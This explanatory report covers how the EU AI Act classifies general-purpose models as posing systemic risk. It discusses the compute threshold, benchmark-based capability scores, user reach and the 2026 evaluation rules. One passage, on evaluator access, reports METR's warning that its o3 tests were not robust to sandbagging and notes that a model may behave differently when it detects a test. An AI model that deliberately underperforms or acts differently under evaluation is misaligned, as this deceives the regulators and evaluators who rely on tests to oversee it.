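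How dangerous a model is depends on its particular strengths as well as its overall capability. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images. Two models with the same general score and the same training compute can therefore differ in how much they would help a hacker. A compute count gives no information about a model's specialisation, its safeguards, or whether anyone can download the model and remove those safeguards, all of which affect the danger.

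### Why regulators still use it

Developers know a model's training compute before training ends, which gives the AI Office time to prepare. No capability test has this practical advantage. The Future Society accepted compute as an interim proxy partly for this reason.

Supporters also say that a compute total leaves little to argue about. That is mostly true when the provider cooperates and the total is far from 10^25 floating-point operations. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. It adds that companies that modify someone else's model may be unable to find out how much compute the original took.

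Training compute is even harder for outsiders to establish. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method can overestimate the compute of efficient models. It gave DeepSeek-V2 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, and it put Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator who suspects that a provider has failed to notify would face the same difficulty.

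The Act lets the Commission designate models that the compute threshold misses. Out-Law wrote in 2025 that the Commission was "highly likely" to consider designating a widely used model like DeepSeek's, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will use that power.

### The complaint that the threshold catches too many models

Many critics of the threshold have the opposite concern, that it captures models that aren't dangerous. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP. The list includes the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023, which are far less capable than today's best models. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it names another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so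 the number at the end of 2026 is certainly higher.

Forecasters expect the number of models above compute thresholds to grow rapidly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Its projection assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the projection for 10^26 may have been too high, at least if other companies have used compute as sparingly as Anthropic.

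The two complaints are compatible, because a threshold can include obsolete models that took a lot of compute and also miss good ones that took little. But moving the threshold cannot fix both problems. To include DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the Commission would have to lower it to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring in many more weak models. Raising it to 10^26 would remove most of the old ones, leaving only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate. The higher threshold would also end the presumption for most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available when they came out.

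### What industry wanted

The submission in the German register asked for that same increase, to 10^26, if possible before the duties began in August 2025. It is anonymous but argues from the position of companies that provide models and cloud platforms. Its diagnosis resembles that of the safety groups. It warns that a compute threshold may include too many models and overlook large gains made with little compute, and it calls capability evaluations the best metric. It accepts compute for now because benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack common standards.

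The submission wanted capability tests as an "optional alternative" to the compute threshold. If providers could choose which measure applied, they would have an incentive to use the tests to move models out of the upper tier, but not to bring efficient models into it. The submission also wanted to stop counting compute spent on synthetic data, arguing that developers often discard much of what they generate and can't trace the rest. This argument has some merit as an accounting matter, but the change would reduce the counted compute of distilled models even further.

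One of the submission's objections deserves more sympathy. The draft guidelines added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used for the original, so according to the submission, companies might skip minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

Google and BSA also criticised the compute metric, but industry and the safety groups wanted different things in its place. Industry was mainly concerned about the burden on models that do not warrant it. The safety groups wanted more scrutiny, whether through the Future of Life Institute's universal audits or the Centre for Future Generations' third tier.

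### Where the Commission's review stands

The Commission has been considering a change since at least the spring of 2025. Out-Law quoted Regnier on two problems, the large number of models above the threshold and DeepSeek's efficiency. It also reported that the AI Office would draw on a study of classification by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and noted that a higher threshold would fit the Commission's wider campaign to cut red tape.

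According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 included the review of the compute threshold among its priorities for secondary legislation under the Act, but "de-prioritised" work on the systemic-risk criteria. It was unclear whether that meant a delay beyond 2026. For anyone worried about efficient models, these priorities are backwards, because the Commission would use the criteria to designate a model below the threshold.

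Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the figure since then. If it adopted one in December 2026, the Parliament and the Council would normally have until March 2027 to object.

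## Measuring capability and reach

Whatever the Commission does about the threshold, it needs other evidence to designate a capable model that took little compute to train. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) published proposals for gathering that evidence. It had worked with 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 on how to classify general-purpose AI models. Their studies include one each on capability, reach and safety tests. They give the experts' opinions and do not bind the Commission.

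### One score from several benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining several into one score. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose varied benchmarks that test general skills, that the best models have not yet mastered, and that are cheap to run. As a rough guide, a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days.
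2. Run the benchmarks on many models, weak and strong, and put the results in a table.
3. Put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread.
4. Use principal components analysis (PCA), a statistical technique, to find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most.
5. Calculate this sum for a new model and compare it with the score of a reference model that the regulator has chosen.

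The method works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A single weighted sum of the scores can therefore keep most of the information in the table and serve as a measure of general capability.

In this invented example, three models take three tests, and the figures in brackets are their results on the common scale. In maths, the average is 40% and the standard deviation is 30 points, so model A's 70% becomes +1.

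| Invented model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (+1) | 70% (+1) | 70% (0) | 1.26 |
| B | 60% (0) | 40% (0) | 90% (+1) | 0.46 |
| C | 40% (−1) | 10% (−1) | 50% (−1) | −1.72 |

PCA weights knowledge and maths at 0.63 each and coding at 0.46. Coding counts for less because it ranks the models differently from the other two tests, which agree with each other. Model A's score is 0.63 × 1 + 0.63 × 1 + 0.46 × 0, or 1.26. Scores calculated this way capture 79% of the variation in the table.

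A new model, D, gets 70% in knowledge, 55% in maths and 80% in coding. Each result is half a standard deviation above average, so D scores 0.5 × (0.63 + 0.63 + 0.46), or 0.86. D has high-impact capabilities if the regulator has chosen B as the reference model, but not if it has chosen A. The regulator still has to set the threshold after ranking the models by score.

### The trial on 33 models

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models with four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take a human expert over half an hour), the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and HumanEval (programming tasks). They also recommend parts of two benchmarks that test models as agents, SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench, but left these out of the trial. The combined score captured 69% of the variation, and with each result written as a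 fraction, the formula was:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

For illustration, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which put the cut-off at 0.99. Eight of the other 32 models scored higher. Two of these, DeepSeek-V3 (1.83) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B (1.11), were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the compute threshold misses them. The capability test would have left out Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 0.52, although Epoch AI estimates that its training took nearly four times the threshold compute.

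That result depends on using GPT-4o as the reference model, which sets an easy cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and write that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Neither is in the table, but an early version of o1 is, with a score of 2.79, second only to o3-mini. If that early version of o1 had been the reference model, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B would both have fallen well short. A capability test identifies efficient models only if the regulator counts a fairly broad group of models as "the most advanced".

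The ranking was fairly stable. Dropping any one benchmark, or adding random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points, changed the order of at most about 23 of the 528 pairs of models. For classification, though, the order matters most near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond would have lifted it above GPT-4o. A provider whose model scored just above or below the cut-off would have good reason to dispute the test conditions.

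### How benchmark scores go wrong

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, came third from last in the trial with a score of −2.66. It kept running out of tokens before it could answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this fault and present the trial only as a proof of concept, but a provider that wanted a low score could cause it on purpose. The main safeguard Hobbhahn and colleagues propose is to prescribe exactly how to run each test. If the regulator then gets a much better result with the provider's stated method, the regulator's result counts. They also expect providers to worry that a low score would put off customers.

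The table contains at least one other odd result. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73% on the hardest MATH problems, as good as the early version of o1. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing results from the rest of the table, which may explain this score. Such errors can affect other models too, because the weights depend on the whole table.

Benchmarks also saturate, which means they can no longer rank the best models because all of them score close to the maximum. In the trial, o3-mini already scored 95% on MATH and 97% on HumanEval. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. That seems late, because they suspected HumanEval had stopped separating the leading models by May 2025. They recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. Each time the cut-off rises, some models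 would lose their high-impact status without becoming any less dangerous.

Public test questions can leak into training data. A model may then reproduce answers from that data instead of working them out, so its score will overstate its ability. Secret questions would prevent this, but providers can't use them to check whether they need to notify the Commission. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore prefer public benchmarks and suggest the regulator could keep secret tests as a check.

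Even if a model's classification depended on benchmarks, a compute count would still be useful as an early warning, because nobody can run the final tests until the model exists.

### Dangerous specialists

In the invented example, B is the best programmer of the three models but scores well below A overall. A regulator that used A as the reference model would leave out B, the model most likely to be useful to a hacker. Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that real models behind the best in general ability may still help with cyberattacks or nuclear attacks, and that high capability does not always mean high risk.

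Vanschoren wants classification to take account of both general capability and the results of safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. To save money, every model would first take cheap capability tests and some checks for manipulation and loss of control. The more expensive tests, for example on biological weapons or hacking, would be for models that did well in the first round or that developers intended for sensitive fields such as medicine. A model with modest general scores but unusual ability in biology could therefore miss the test that would reveal that ability.

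The proposal resembles one from the Future of Life Institute in 2023, in which Brakel and Uuk asked for outside auditors to test every general-purpose system for dangerous capabilities. Their version had no initial screening round, so it would have caught more specialised models but cost much more. Either version would be only as good as the available tests. According to Vanschoren, cybersecurity tests are quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, and the field lacks common standards.

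### Counting users

A model with no exceptional abilities can still affect a whole society if enough people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on bias, a model's tendency to select or frame information in a particular way. Slanted answers that hardly matter individually can, in their millions, shift public opinion, reinforce prejudices or spread a misconception about climate change, even if no one misuses the model.

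Suppose 30 million Europeans use a mediocre chatbot in a messaging app, and its answers on one political question always lean the same way. If the chatbot changes the mind of one user in 200, that is 150,000 people. Now suppose another company offers one of the best models in the world to only 300 researchers. That model will not sway an election, but a single malicious user, or a thief who copies it, might do enormous damage. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They consider the harms from reach less severe but almost certainly already happening.

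They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing questions into a chatbot. Someone who merely reads an article written by AI does not count, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model. For each model, companies would report three monthly figures:

- the number of registered users who sent more than a set number of requests through a website or app
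- the number of internet addresses that did the same without registering
- the number of users who sent requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model

API figures alone would be misleading, since one API customer may run an app with a million users. The company behind the app would therefore report its users as well. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. The total would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be small.

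Röttger and colleagues suggest making companies report once they have thousands of users, and treating reach as relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions. The Act's presumption based on 10,000 business users instead depends on how many firms have access to a model, not how many people use it. Nobody knows enough about current usage to set the new figures well, so Röttger and colleagues would first collect reports for several months. They do not address whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

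User counts become available even later than test scores, because a model has no users before its release. If the regulator counts users separately for each version, as the study does, a new version of a popular chatbot also starts with no users, even though millions of people may switch to it within days.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model for download, other people can run it on their own computers without sending requests through the developer's servers, so the developer can count downloads but not users. One download may serve a student who tries the model once, or a company that offers it to a million customers. Röttger and colleagues also reject likes, search volumes and news coverage as substitutes. These figures do not show how many people in the EU use the model in a given month, and some are easy to manipulate. Surveys would not help much either,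 because people who use ChatGPT often do not know which model they are using.

The study proposes that all companies running a model for others report how many users they serve, whether or not they developed it. This would work well for large hosting services but would miss small ones. If 2,000 firms each ran the same model for 3,000 employees, and only companies with more than 5,000 users had to report, six million users would go unreported. The study leaves out people who run a model purely for themselves because it assumes there are too few of them to matter. That assumption may become weaker if more apps run models directly on people's phones.

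### Designation on reach alone

Röttger and colleagues believe considering reach is consistent with the law. But Article 3 ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so if the Commission designated a model with modest capabilities only because it was popular, the provider could go to court.

It is hard to say who would win. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category and so undermines its own aim of legal certainty. The Commission's case would be stronger if it included evidence of capability as well as reach. Röttger and colleagues themselves propose reach as one criterion among several.

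The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may also deal with some of the harm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises Lena-Maria Böswald's analysis of ChatGPT's designation under the DSA. Böswald, a policy researcher at the organisation interface, considers the DSA the main framework for risks that ChatGPT's design and use create for elections, minors and fundamental rights. But the DSA does not regulate how companies train models, so it cannot replace the AI Act.

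### What a thorough evaluation needs

A score on public benchmarks may be enough for the AI Office to examine a model more closely, but finding out how dangerous the model is takes deeper testing. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for such evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's April reply, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), supported much of the draft and asked for changes on access, independence, time and publicity. The final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), has been in force since 10 August 2026.

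The Institute wanted evaluators to have more than API access. It cited an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had limited information about the model and warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if its provider is honest. The final rules let the Commission demand access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

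Uuk also asked for explicit access to versions of the model without safety measures, since refusals of dangerous requests may make it harder to see what a model could do. The final text does not mention such versions, although employee-level access could include them.

The Institute got part of what it wanted on evaluators' independence. Evaluators must declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment, and the Commission can dismiss them if serious doubts arise. It must also consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months when choosing them. The Institute had wanted recent conflicts of interest to disqualify candidates automatically from August 2028, and evaluators to be barred from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, but the Commission adopted neither proposal.

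The regulation did not adopt the requests on testing time and publication. The Institute had asked for evaluation periods that matched a model's complexity and risk and could be extended. The regulation requires the Commission to set a deadline for the provider to grant access, but it sets no minimum time for the tests. It also does not require publication of summaries of the findings, so outsiders may never learn why the Commission decided that a model below the threshold did or did not pose systemic risk.

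The access rules matter only once the Commission has a legal basis for evaluating a model. If it has not yet designated the model, that basis is clearest after a qualified alert.

### The people available to do it

Screening many models would be cheap. Testing 33 models on six benchmarks would cost at most about $200,000 at the study's limit of $1,000 per benchmark for each model. At its limit of three working days per benchmark, the testing would take at most 594 working days, or less than three years of one person's time. The AI Office could probably run public benchmarks on any model it can download or buy access to, without waiting for the provider to notify it, which would be a practical way to look for efficient models.

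Detailed evaluations need far more expertise, and the AI Office has few people for them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported: more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

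The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit senior staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit had no head and that the office still had no lead scientific adviser months after applications closed. The European Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as adviser, and his work includes model testing.

The Commission can also hire outside evaluators, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel without an open call. But the Future of Life Institute warned in its April submission that very few people are qualified, so it was willing to let evaluators come straight from AI companies until August 2028, provided they cut their current ties.
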